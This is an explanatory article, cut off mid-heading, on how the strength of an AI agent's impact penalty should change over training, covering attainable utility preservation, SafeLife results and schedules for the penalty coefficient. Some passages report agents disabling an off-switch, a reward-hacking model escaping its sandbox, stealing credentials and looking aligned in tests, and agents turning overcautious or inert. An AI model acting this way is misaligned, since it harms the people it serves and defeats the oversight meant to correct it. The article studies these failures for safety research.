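# How the strength of an AI agent's impact penalty should change over training

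## What an impact penalty is and what its strength does

An impact penalty is an amount subtracted from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or gains power over it. Designers use it to discourage damage that nobody thought to forbid. One coefficient, the penalty strength, sets how much impact counts against success at the task. If the coefficient is too small, the agent completes its task but breaks things along the way, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing, because inaction incurs no penalty. Designers have to pick a value in between. Because an agent changes a great deal while it learns, they also have to decide whether that value should rise during training, fall, follow the harm they measure, or stay fixed.

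### Reward, policy and side effects

Impact penalties are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

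Anything designers leave out of a reward function counts for zero, so an agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase. Breaking the vase is a side effect, meaning a disruption that the task did not require and the reward function did not cover. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares this case with an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both agents do something irreversible, so a ban on irreversible change would save the vase but also rule out the omelette, however large the reward for making one. A penalty can protect the vase and still allow the omelette, but only if its coefficient is large enough to outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through the vase and small enough not to outweigh the value of the omelette.

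### The general form

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote down the form that most later proposals share:

U = u − μR

Here u is the agent's task score, R measures its impact, and μ is the coefficient. Armstrong and Levinstein require that u have a maximum, which the agent can get close to without great difficulty, and that R have no maximum. If u had no maximum, an agent could accept an enormous impact in exchange for an even larger gain on its task.

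Later papers write the coefficient as μ, β or, most often, λ. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the rest of the penalty, the impact measure, into two choices: a baseline, which is the state or action with which the designer compares the agent's effects, and a deviation measure, which turns the difference into a number. Task reward and impact come in different units, and λ converts between them. Maximizing reward minus λ times impact gives the same solution as maximizing reward alone under some fixed cap on impact, so a designer who picks λ also implicitly picks a cap, usually without knowing its value.

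*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this form. It defines an action's utility as its outcome minus β times its harm rate, where harm is measured relative to a reference action and β expresses the designer's risk aversion. One of its motivating cases is surgery for early-stage patients, who may end up worse off than with a less invasive treatment.

### Attainable utility preservation

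The impact measure discussed most in arguments about penalty strength is attainable utility preservation (AUP). *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) observes that designers misstate reward functions and then correct them. Correction works only if the agent has not already destroyed something the corrected task needs. For example, a factory robot that has smashed an expensive machine cannot make widgets under the new reward function. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to do well at other goals, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to achieve the right goal, which nobody has yet specified.

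The formula needs Q-values. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible from there on. It measures how much of a goal remains within reach after that action. The designer picks a set of auxiliary rewards, which are goals other than the task, and the agent learns a Q-value for each. Write ∅ for the no-op, the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all the auxiliary rewards, of how far the action moves the Q-value from where doing nothing would leave it:

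PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

A normalizing term adds up what the agent could attain by doing nothing:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

And the reward on which the agent trains is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is now the ordinary task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ, loosely, as the designer's degree of belief that R is wrong.

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary rewards, each with a Q-value of 10 if the robot does nothing, so SCALE is 20. Breaking a machine lowers one Q-value to 4 and leaves the other unchanged, so PENALTY is 6 and the robot loses 0.3λ. Taking a master key to every storeroom raises both Q-values to 14, so PENALTY is 8 and the robot loses 0.4λ, although it has broken nothing.

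Taking the master key is penalized only because the penalty uses absolute values. If it counted only losses, the robot could take the key without penalty. Gains matter because an agent that becomes better able to achieve nearly every goal has gained power, which makes it harder to correct (it might be able to avoid being switched off, for example), even though getting better at the right goal is unobjectionable in itself. AUP therefore limits power as well as damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had listed a penalty on impact separately from a penalty on influence, which would keep an agent out of positions from which it could easily cause side effects. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combines the two in its aim of agents that have limited impact and do not seek power on their own account, a goal short of fully aligning them with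 human interests. However, Naiff and Goel explain in *Low-impact agency* (2023) that a penalty on the agent's own gains does not restrain a second agent that it builds and then leaves uncontrolled.

The auxiliary rewards do not have to resemble anything that people care about. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and in small gridworlds (grids of squares on which an agent pushes crates and avoids people) five random rewards were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck for good. Their explanation is that an agent's prospects for different goals tend to rise and fall together. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a much harder test environment on Conway's Game of Life, a system of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, in which a careless move can set off changes far across the board. Turner, Ratzlaff and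 Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained AUP agents there with a single auxiliary reward. On most tasks these agents disturbed far fewer bystander cells than agents without a penalty, though on one task the reduction was only about a quarter.

The two sets of experiments also show that a value of λ means little on its own. The gridworld agents used λ = 0.67 by default, and the SafeLife agents finished training at λ = 0.1. These values can't be compared directly, because the SafeLife penalty averages over the auxiliary rewards and leaves out SCALE. Dividing by SCALE cancels the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. If a designer doubles every auxiliary reward, PENALTY and SCALE both double and their ratio stays the same. Nothing cancels the units of the task reward, so a designer who multiplies it by ten has to multiply λ by ten to get the same behaviour.

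### Relative reachability and the choice of baseline

AUP generalizes an earlier measure, relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced. In place of goals it uses states. The reachability of one state from another is close to 1 if the agent can get there in a few steps, smaller if the trip is long, and 0 if the agent can never get there. Relative reachability takes the state the agent is in, compares it with the baseline state, and averages the loss of reachability over all states x:

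d = (1/N) Σₓ max(reach(baseline → x) − reach(current → x), 0)

with N the number of states. Averaging over all states makes the measure sensitive to size. A cruder measure, which asks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The "max" with zero means that relative reachability counts losses and ignores gains, so it limits damage but leaves the master key free.

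Both measures need a baseline, and the literature has three.

- The starting state is the world as it stood when the agent began. It takes no computation, but every natural change then counts against the agent, down to the moving hands of a clock.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline lets everything the agent has done so far stand and asks what would follow if it did nothing at this one step. AUP uses this one, which is why Q(s, ∅) appears in its formula.

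In all three, the baseline is a point from which to measure change, not a standard of good performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws this distinction when it compares this literature with work that uses "no optimization" as a benchmark for results. The baseline is also not always safe. Wainwright and Eckersley observe that an agent driving a car might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action.

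### Three plans and the usable range

A small example shows what λ does once the impact measure is chosen. An agent can choose among three plans. Doing nothing earns reward 0 and has impact 0. A careful plan earns 0.8 with impact 0.2. A reckless plan earns the full 1.0 with impact 1.0. The agent picks the plan with the highest value of reward minus λ times impact.

| λ | Do nothing | Careful plan | Reckless plan | The agent picks |
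|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | reckless |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.90 | reckless |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | careful and reckless tie |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | careful |
| 4 | 0 | 0.00 | −3.00 | careful and nothing tie |
| 5 | 0 | −0.20 | −4.00 | nothing |

The careful plan scores higher than the reckless one when 0.8 − 0.2λ > 1.0 − λ, which means λ > 0.25. It scores higher than doing nothing when 0.8 − 0.2λ > 0, which means λ < 4. The agent therefore does the task carefully when λ is between 0.25 and 4, which is the usable range. Below this range, the penalty is too weak to prevent the unwanted impact. Above it, the agent learns to do nothing because that avoids the penalty, a failure called collapse into inaction.

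Both edges follow from one rule. The penalty makes an agent choose a plan with less reward and less impact over one with more of each only if λ exceeds the extra reward divided by the extra impact. The reckless plan offers 0.2 more reward than the careful one for 0.8 more impact, so the agent prefers the careful plan once λ exceeds 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The careful plan offers 0.8 more reward than doing nothing for 0.2 more impact, so the agent prefers to do nothing once λ exceeds 0.8/0.2, or 4.

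Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a general result for the upper edge. For each state and each action other than the baseline action, they divide the action's extra utility by its extra penalty. When λ is at least as large as the largest of these ratios, the agent chooses the baseline action in every state. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a penalty above zero for every action except the baseline. In the example, the ratios are 4 for the careful plan and 1 for the reckless one, so the upper edge is 4.

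In the gridworld experiments, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent could then attain none of its auxiliary rewards, so their Q-values fell to zero, PENALTY equaled SCALE, and the agent's net reward for success was 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues report that the agent never went to the goal when λ was above 1. Their SafeLife agents stopped moving altogether at the highest penalty strengths tested. *RLVP* (2026) used a penalty for rule violations and no reward for the outcome, and task success fell to zero in every repetition of the training. That penalty was not an impact measure, but the same mechanism applies, since inaction is the best available policy when only the penalty matters.

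The range in the example is wide, with a top sixteen times its bottom, but a range this wide isn't guaranteed. Suppose the careful plan were clumsier and earned 0.4 with impact 0.5. The agent would then prefer it to the reckless plan only if λ were above 1.2, and to doing nothing only if λ were below 0.8, so no value of λ would make the agent choose it. As the designer lowered λ from a high value, the agent would switch directly from doing nothing to the reckless plan at λ = 1. A usable range exists only if the careful plan earns more reward per unit of impact than the reckless plan earns for each unit of impact beyond the careful plan's.

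A designer who knew these rewards and impacts could work out the range, but could then also simply forbid the reckless plan. In practice, the designer knows neither end of the range. Both ends also move during training, because they depend on which plans the agent can find and carry out. A value of λ inside the range at one stage can therefore lie outside it at another, which is why people propose changing λ over training.

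### Four views and two kinds of schedule

Four views compete on what to do about it.

- Start weak and strengthen: let the agent learn its task under a light penalty, then raise λ so that it learns to do the task with less impact.
- Start strong and relax: begin with λ so high that the agent does nothing, and lower it until useful work appears.
- Follow measured harm: raise λ after harmful outcomes and lower it after harmless ones, in place of a timetable.
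- Fix the measure first: if the impact measure fails to tell harmful change from harmless change, no value of λ and no schedule will make the agent both safe and useful.

The first two often don't conflict, even though they appear to, because they concern different kinds of schedule. A schedule within a run changes λ while one agent trains. In the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues raised λ linearly from 0.001 to 0.1 over the last 3.9 million of 5 million training steps. A schedule across runs changes λ from one trained or deployed agent to the next. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a schedule of this kind, which starts with a very large μ and reduces it until the agent does something useful, though they doubt that this is safe. They are concerned with a powerful system whose first harmful action could be very damaging, whereas the SafeLife schedule helps a simulated agent learn,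 and its mistakes during training hurt nobody. Overman and Bayati's rule for following measured harm fits neither description exactly, because it adjusts λ after each action of an agent that is already at work and not being trained.

A designer could combine the two by strengthening the penalty within each run and lowering its final strength from one run to the next. In the three-plan example, λ might rise from 0 to 8 for the first agent, from 0 to 6 for the second, and from 0 to 3.5 for the third. The first two agents would finish by doing nothing, and the third would finish with the careful plan.

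## The case for starting weak and strengthening

An untrained agent fails at most of what it tries, so it earns almost no task reward, but its attempts still change the world and incur the penalty. If the penalty is at full strength from the first step, the agent's best policy is to do nothing. It then gains no experience of the task and never gets good enough for the task reward to outweigh the penalty. Supporters of raising λ within a run therefore start with a light penalty and strengthen it once the agent is earning task reward that it would lose by doing nothing.

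### How the usable range moves as the agent learns

To extend the three-plan example to a beginner, suppose that the agent's attempts at the careful and reckless plans each succeed with probability p, and that a failed attempt has as much impact as a successful one. On average, the careful plan then scores 0.8p − 0.2λ and the reckless plan scores p − λ. The careful plan beats doing nothing when λ is below 4p, and it beats the reckless plan when λ is above 0.25p. Both ends of the range of λ that favors the careful plan therefore rise in proportion to the agent's skill.

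| Success rate p | Lower edge (0.25p) | Upper edge (4p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

A fixed λ of 1 suits the skilled agent, but for the beginner, which succeeds once in twenty attempts, the penalty is five times too strong, and it learns to do nothing. With λ fixed at 0.1, the beginner learns the task and then settles on the reckless plan. No constant value works, because λ must be below 0.2 at the start of training and above 0.25 at the end. A λ that rises with p can stay within the workable range throughout.

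By the same arithmetic, a beginner that succeeds once in ten attempts has an upper edge of 0.4, so a constant λ of 0.3 works throughout training and no schedule is needed. A schedule is more likely to be needed if the agent starts out less competent than this, or if it breaks more than an expert does, which lowers its upper edge below the value in the table. An agent that starts from a pretrained language model or has examples to copy may never be incompetent enough for a constant penalty to stop it.

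The speed of the rise also matters. Suppose a fully skilled agent has settled on the reckless plan. While λ is between 0.25 and 1, the careful plan scores highest and doing nothing scores lowest, so the agent gains by taking more care and loses by stopping. Once λ exceeds 1, the reckless plan scores below zero, so the agent also gains by stopping. The careful plan still scores highest, but an agent that has rarely tried it is more likely to discover the gain from stopping. A slow rise gives the agent time to switch to the careful plan before λ exceeds 1.

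Engineers who train robots have run into the same problem. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a four-legged robot received rewards for moving at a commanded velocity and penalties meant to refine its gait. Sometimes it learned to stand still, which kept several of the penalties low. The designers then multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rose from 0 to 1 during training, so that the robot first learned to follow the command in any manner and then learned to walk well. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cruder version for a simulated four-propeller drone. It trains the drone first with no penalty for leaving the safe region and then with the full penalty, to avoid poor exploration at the beginning.

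### SafeLife 1.0

Wainwright and Eckersley applied a rising penalty to side effects in 2019. In their SafeLife environment, the agent moves around a grid and can add or remove single live cells. It earns three points for each live cell it creates in a marked goal area, one point for each unwanted red cell it removes, and one point for reaching the exit. Nearby green patterns earn nothing and are often fragile, so damage to them measures how careless the agent is.

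Wainwright and Eckersley trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. The agent lost λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the goal cells and the cell the agent occupied, and got λ back whenever it restored a cell. They raised the penalty slowly to its maximum during training, and they also made the task more demanding. At first, an agent could leave a level without achieving anything. After 500,000 steps (a million for the tasks that involved creating patterns), they began to raise the share of the level that it had to complete, eventually to 30%.

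The table gives their results on levels where nothing moves unless the agent disturbs it. Each row shows results for a different maximum λ. Task scores and side effects are fractions of their largest possible values, averaged over 100 levels that each agent played ten times.

| Maximum λ | Creating patterns: task score | Creating patterns: side effects | Removing patterns: task score | Removing patterns: side effects |
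|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Wainwright and Eckersley considered λ = 1.0 a good compromise, although they still called the agents' safety quite poor. On the creation task, that value reduced side effects by 40% and the task score by an eighth. Raising λ from 1.0 to 2.0 then reduced side effects by 38% and the task score by 36%, so the agent was mostly doing less rather than taking more care. Its episodes also averaged about 980 steps, close to the 1,000-step limit, so it seldom finished a level. On the removal task, the same increase did make the agent somewhat more careful, since side effects fell by about half and the task score by only about a quarter. With larger penalties, the agents tended toward inaction and never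 completed their goals, and on levels where new cells appear at random, this happened at much lower values of λ.

These results show how the final λ affects an agent, but not how raising it gradually does. Wainwright and Eckersley increased the penalty during training for every agent that had one, so there is no agent with a constant penalty for comparison. Each row also comes from a single trained agent, so small differences, such as the slightly higher task scores at 2.0 than at 1.5, probably mean nothing.

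### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

A year later, Turner and colleagues replaced the count of changed cells with attainable utility preservation. First, the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and they used its observations to train an encoder, a network that compressed each view of the board into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward. For the next million steps, they trained a second network to estimate Q-values for that reward. Finally, they trained an agent on the task itself, raising λ linearly from 0.001 to 0.1.

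They explain in their appendix that a low λ lets the agent concentrate on the task early in training, and that gradually increasing λ then encourages it to earn the same reward with fewer side effects. They add that if the penalty for side effects becomes too large too quickly, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and picks the no-op to escape the penalty.

They compared AUP with PPO agents that had no penalty.

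| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, few green cells | 28% | slightly higher |
| Removing patterns | about 75% | about equal |
| Creating patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Creating patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, covers this work in its second chapter and describes AUP as scaling up without sacrificing performance on the intended task. That is true of three of these tasks but not of the one with more green cells, where the AUP agents also spent far longer on each level (about 780 steps, compared with 472 without a penalty).

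On the first task in the table, the AUP agent matched the unpenalized agent's reward after 2.5 million steps, 1.4 million of them spent training on the task itself. By then λ had reached about 0.037, a little over a third of its final value. Most of the strengthening therefore came after the agent had learned the task, which fits the case for starting weak. But the unpenalized agent needed 2 million steps to converge, so the penalized agent learned the task faster. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty acted as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides an agent toward useful behaviour. If they are right, a penalty can help an agent early in training, and the low start may have mattered less than their appendix suggests.

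They also varied the final λ, using 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving, even though the penalty had started weak. But λ rose over the same 3.9 million steps in each case, so a higher final value also meant a faster rise. The agent heading for 5 passed 0.1, the default agent's final strength, after about 77,000 steps, when it can hardly have begun to learn. It may have stopped because a λ of 5 is too strong for any agent, or because λ rose before it had learned the task. Separating the two explanations would require an agent that learned the task before λ was raised to 5.

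None of the agents in this sweep had a constant λ. The paper's list of settings gives a single value, 0.001, for a version of AUP whose auxiliary reward came from a random projection of the screen rather than from the encoder. This version had little effect on most tasks, but it removed 48% of the side effects on the one with random new cells. It isn't a test of the schedule, because its auxiliary reward was different and its λ was a hundredth of the default agent's final value.

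Both SafeLife experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and used small networks trained from scratch on a game. They show that an agent with a rising penalty can learn a task and cause less damage than an agent with no penalty, but not whether a constant penalty of the right size would have done equally well.

### Rising penalties against constant ones

No published experiment appears to have compared a rising, a constant and a falling λ for an impact penalty with all else equal. Some studies have made part of this comparison with other kinds of penalty.

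*Safety Modulation* (2025) tests a close analogue of starting with a weak impact penalty. Its method limits how much cost an agent may incur, with a schedule that keeps the limit loose early in training. The limit plays the same role as penalty strength, so a loose limit corresponds to a low λ. When the final limit applied throughout training instead, the agent earned much less reward in one simulated navigation task, PointGoal2, and its results varied more. The paper concludes that an agent can, in some circumstances, fail to learn an effective policy without an early period under a relaxed limit. The cost here covers hazards that the designers specified in advance, but the obstacle to learning is the same one that motivates a weak start.

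In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) gave an agent a separate Q-value for each part of its reward and used a weighted sum of these to choose actions. This let them calculate how much each part influenced the agent's decisions. When they found parts that were discouraging exploration, they gradually introduced the Q-values for those parts into the choice of actions, and they report that this mitigated the problem. Their design also makes any schedule for λ easier to apply, because the designer can change the weight without changing what each network has to predict. In an ordinary agent, the learned values have λ built into them and go out of date whenever it changes.

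*TherapyGym* (2026) trained therapy chatbots with a penalty for unsafe replies and tried four constant strengths. At 0.2 and 1.0, the total reward often turned negative early in training, the updates became unstable and the model explored too little. With no penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. The final design used a constant 0.1, which kept violations low and preserved the gains in therapeutic skill. These results support the premise that a strong penalty at the start harms learning, but a weaker constant penalty solved the problem without a schedule. A pretrained chatbot already produces passable replies when this training begins, so it may have been able to learn under a penalty of 0.1 from the start.

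*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compared a λ that varied between 3 and 10 with a constant λ of 30. The constant penalty made every reply safe but suppressed many useful ones. The changing penalty still let through about half of the unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get around a model's safety training. The constant penalty's greater strength could account for all of these differences.

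Schedules do better in *SafeExplorer* (2026), which varied the radius of the region that its method treats as safe. It compared a linear schedule with four constant radii, using ten training runs each. In a simulated running task, HalfCheetah, the schedule led to about 15 falls during training and a reward of 3,855. The constant radii led to between 1,400 and 5,000 falls, and the best reward among them was about 3,900. The schedule also did better on a second robot, but on a third a well-chosen constant was competitive in both safety and reward. According to the paper, the schedule's benefit there was that it removed the need to search for the right constant. That may be the most realistic claim for schedules in general. However, the radius is not a penalty strength, and the comparison includes only one direction of change.

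A falling penalty has also beaten a constant one. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) trained agents on unreliable reward signals and added a penalty to stop them from simply agreeing with those signals. On CartPole, a balancing task, a penalty that started at 0.4 and declined gave more stable learning than one that stayed at 0.4. Late in training, the agent has learned to act sensibly, and too large a penalty keeps it from agreeing with signals that are mostly right. This penalty has nothing to do with harm, so the result is weak evidence about side effects, but it suggests that the right direction depends on the penalty's purpose.

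### Penalizing rule violations in language-model agents

The fullest recent study of collapse into inaction is *RLVP* (July 2026), which concerns language models that act on a user's behalf, such as by making phone calls or running computer commands. Its penalty applies to specified rule violations that a program can check, such as deleting files or repeating a request that someone has just refused, rather than to impact in general.

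The collapse results from how the agent is trained. The agent attempts each task several times, and the update depends on how each attempt's score compares with the group's average. Suppose that four attempts all fail, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 violations, and that the agent gave up immediately in the attempt with none. The average score is −1.5λ. Giving up scores 0, which is better than average, so the update makes giving up more likely. No attempt succeeded, so there is no reward to offset this effect.

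A low λ may not help here. Many implementations divide the differences from the average by their standard deviation, and in a group where every attempt fails, λ then cancels out. A penalty of 0.001 pushes the agent toward giving up as hard as a penalty of 1. The designer would have to set λ to exactly zero until the agent succeeded at least some of the time. (*RLVP* itself normalizes the reward for success and the penalty separately, so that neither drowns out the other.)

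The experiment in which a penalty alone drove success to zero used Qwen3-30B, an open language model, on mathematical proofs that software can verify step by step. It penalized invalid steps. When the model also received credit for progress, two of three runs still collapsed, but the third reached perfect success. The three signals without a penalty worked in every run.

*RLVP* avoids the collapse without starting from a weak penalty. It keeps the reward for success, adds a credit for obeying a rule alongside the penalty for breaking it, and includes a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour early in training. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents rewarded only for success broke rules in nearly every episode, while the full method brought violations close to zero and kept task success high. On TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands, violations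 fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode. Agents also took about three times as many productive actions, so they had not become passive. But task success was only around 10% with or without the penalty, so this result does not show that a capable agent would keep its performance.

Demonstrations can also solve a problem that a weak penalty cannot. In one test, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write silently failed. No agent tried this sequence unprompted, so every method that relied on reward alone scored zero, including the one with no penalty. After a single scripted demonstration, the agent succeeded on every new case.

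For rule violations, then, a weak start looks unnecessary if the designer can supply demonstrations and a reward for success. This result applies only partly to impact penalties. When only rule violations are penalized, an agent that follows the rules incurs no penalty, so the careful plan in the three-plan example would score higher than doing nothing at any λ. The only risk is that the agent never finds that plan, and a demonstration removes that risk. Under an impact penalty, even careful work is penalized because it has some impact. Demonstrations would raise the beginner's success rate, which would raise the upper edge of the usable range. That could make a constant λ workable from the start, but λ would still have an upper limit.

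The study's own schedule does the opposite, reducing the penalties and credits to zero once the agent complies consistently. In a multi-stage file task, agents trained with the full penalties and credits throughout became overcautious, and their episodes became needlessly long. Removing both kept the final success rate higher.

### Whether a later penalty removes early habits

The main objection to a weak start is that the agent learns careless habits early, and strengthening the penalty later may only suppress them. The agent would then behave well in situations where the stronger penalty applied during training, and carelessly elsewhere.

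*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), by Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright, Monte MacDiarmid and Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, provides the most relevant recent evidence. They trained a large language model on 80 environments in which it could cheat (known as reward hacking). The model learned to cheat, and also did worse things that the training had not called for. In simulated security tests, it escaped from its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack. What an agent learns while bad behaviour goes unpenalized can therefore spread well beyond the tasks on which it learned.

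The model appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaving, and the researchers warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem. This matters for a rising penalty because the designer judges its success by whether side effects fall during training. Side effects would fall even if the agent had kept its careless habits and only learned to avoid them where they are penalised.

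The parallel is limited because reward hacking earned the model high scores directly, whereas an agent under a weak impact penalty benefits from recklessness only when it is faster or easier. In the three-plan example, the difference is 0.2. Qi and colleagues also did not add a penalty afterwards, so their experiment does not show whether one would remove the learned behavior or only suppress it. Testing the objection would require training two agents that finish at the same λ, one after a weak start and one without, then comparing their side effects on unfamiliar tasks or after the penalty is removed. Neither SafeLife study did this, and Turner and colleagues evaluated their agents on the same levels they had used for training.

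*RLVP* offers indirect evidence for both sides. Its final step removes the penalty and relies on the agent to keep complying, which assumes that a habit can outlast the signal that created it. If good habits last, careless ones might too. But the cases differ somewhat, because a rising penalty trains against the careless habit, while nothing has to train against the compliant one after the penalty is gone.

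Side effects can also fall early in training without a penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley found that their unpenalized agents' side effects fell by 30 to 50% near the start of training, as the agents acted less aimlessly and focused on their goals. Later improvement at the task did not make them any safer. This suggests that the worrying habits form after the agent has become competent, if the penalty is still too weak to make avoiding side effects worthwhile.

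A designer can reduce that risk and still start with a weak penalty, but the penalty must be above zero from the start and must rise as the agent improves. In the extended three-plan example, an agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts already prefers the careful plan when λ is above 0.0125, and it keeps trying as long as λ is below 0.2. The AUP agents in SafeLife had some penalty from their first step on the task, while the Solo12 robot and the quadrotor began with none, so the objection applies more strongly to them. In practice, the designer does not know these limits, and a λ that rises on a fixed schedule can end up below the lower one if the agent learns quickly.

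Starting with a weak penalty also has a drawback during training. Turner and colleagues point out that AUP shapes only the agent's final policy, so the agent can still make serious mistakes while it learns. Those mistakes are harmless in a simulator, but the agents discussed in *RLVP* learn from real phone calls, which can't be undone, so a period of lightly penalized violations would harm real people.

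## The case for starting strong and relaxing

When an agent acts in the world during training, setting λ too low is riskier than setting it too high. If λ is too high, the agent does nothing, and the designer loses some time and tries a lower value. But an agent whose λ is too low may do damage that no later change of λ can undo. Supporters of relaxing the penalty therefore begin with λ far above any plausible usable range and lower it from one agent to the next until an agent does useful work. A weak start makes sense when mistakes during training do little harm.

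Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency* structures this reasoning by treating the repeated correction of a reward function as a game with many rounds, scored by the total over all of them. Suppose there are ten rounds, and a careful agent earns 0.8 in each. If the first agent does nothing and the next nine are careful, the designer ends with 7.2. A reckless first agent earns 1.0, but if it destroys the equipment, the other nine rounds earn nothing.

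Naiff and Goel make a similar point about errors in the impact measure. Overestimating an action's impact restricts the agent more than necessary and makes it somewhat less capable, but they consider this better than underestimating. Doubling every impact estimate has the same effect as doubling λ, so their point also applies to penalty strength.

The argument assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which isn't true for a self-driving car, for example. Starting such an agent with a very high λ is cautious only if the designer replaces the no-op with a safe default, such as braking gently to a stop.

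### Armstrong and Levinstein's dial

Armstrong and Levinstein describe lowering μ, their symbol for λ, from a very high value as tuning a dial. They call this the most obvious way to get useful work from a low-impact AI, but give two reasons to doubt that it is safe.

Their first objection is that the designer has little idea what μ should be, and therefore how fast to reduce it. The AI might still do nothing after a million reductions, and the next one might skip the safe values and land on a dangerous one. Nothing guarantees a wide range of safe values between inaction and danger, though people tend to imagine one.

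Their second objection, which they call the central failure, is that some tasks may have no safe value of μ. They measure impact against a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. In the actual world, people may notice that the AI did something, report it and discuss it, and this could affect the later development of AI, economic policy and even philosophy. If the AI can predict such effects, even a modest useful action has a large impact, so the AI can avoid a large impact only by doing nothing.

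The second objection applies more to some impact measures than to others. AUP tracks only the agent's own prospects, so a news story about the agent adds nothing to the penalty unless it changes those prospects, as it might if it made people more likely to switch the agent off. Armstrong and Levinstein respond by changing what counts as impact. For example, a designer could exempt the content of the AI's messages, so that the penalty blocks every other route of influence. They acknowledge that the message could still be very dangerous.

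Naiff and Goel add that a designer may not notice when μ has left the safe range. An agent may foresee long-term effects of its actions that its designers do not, so its behavior could look safe when it isn't. They also warn that the range may be unstable, so a value that is safe for one agent might not be safe for the next.

### The λ sweep in the gridworlds

Turner and colleagues are more optimistic about adjusting the penalty's strength, λ. They trained separate gridworld agents at different values of λ and recorded whether each one completed its task and whether it caused the side effect. In the level where the agent can trap a crate in a corner, side effects appeared at small values of λ. At the default of 0.67, the agents reached the goal without trapping the crate, and above 1, no agent reached the goal. They conclude that a designer can seemingly decrease λ until the agent behaves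 effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't conservative enough.

Two features of this experiment made λ easier to set than it would normally be. The upper edge of the range was at 1 for every set of random auxiliary rewards, so a designer who knew this could start just above it. The agents also moved at random for the first 4,000 of their 6,000 training episodes, regardless of λ, so a strong penalty could not keep them from learning about the goal.

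Most agents explore less when a penalty discourages them, so lowering a constant λ from run to run can fail even if a wide range of values would work for a skilled agent. The beginner from the previous section, for example, succeeds once in twenty attempts and gives up when λ is above 0.2. If the designer starts at λ = 64 and halves it after each run, every agent does nothing until λ reaches 0.125. The agent trained at 0.125 keeps trying and becomes skilled, but a skilled agent prefers the reckless plan when λ is below 0.25, so the first agent to do any work is reckless. Letting λ rise to its final value within each run would avoid this.

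Another gridworld level shows the kind of jump that Armstrong and Levinstein feared. An off-switch shuts the agent down before it can reach the goal, unless the agent disables the switch. The version of AUP that learned without a model of its environment left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. A designer lowering λ would have gone straight from an agent that never reached the goal to one that disabled its off-switch. But a version that planned several steps ahead left the switch alone at the default λ of 0.67. The first version compared acting with doing nothing over a single step, too short a time to show most of the effect of avoiding shutdown.

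### How large a step is safe

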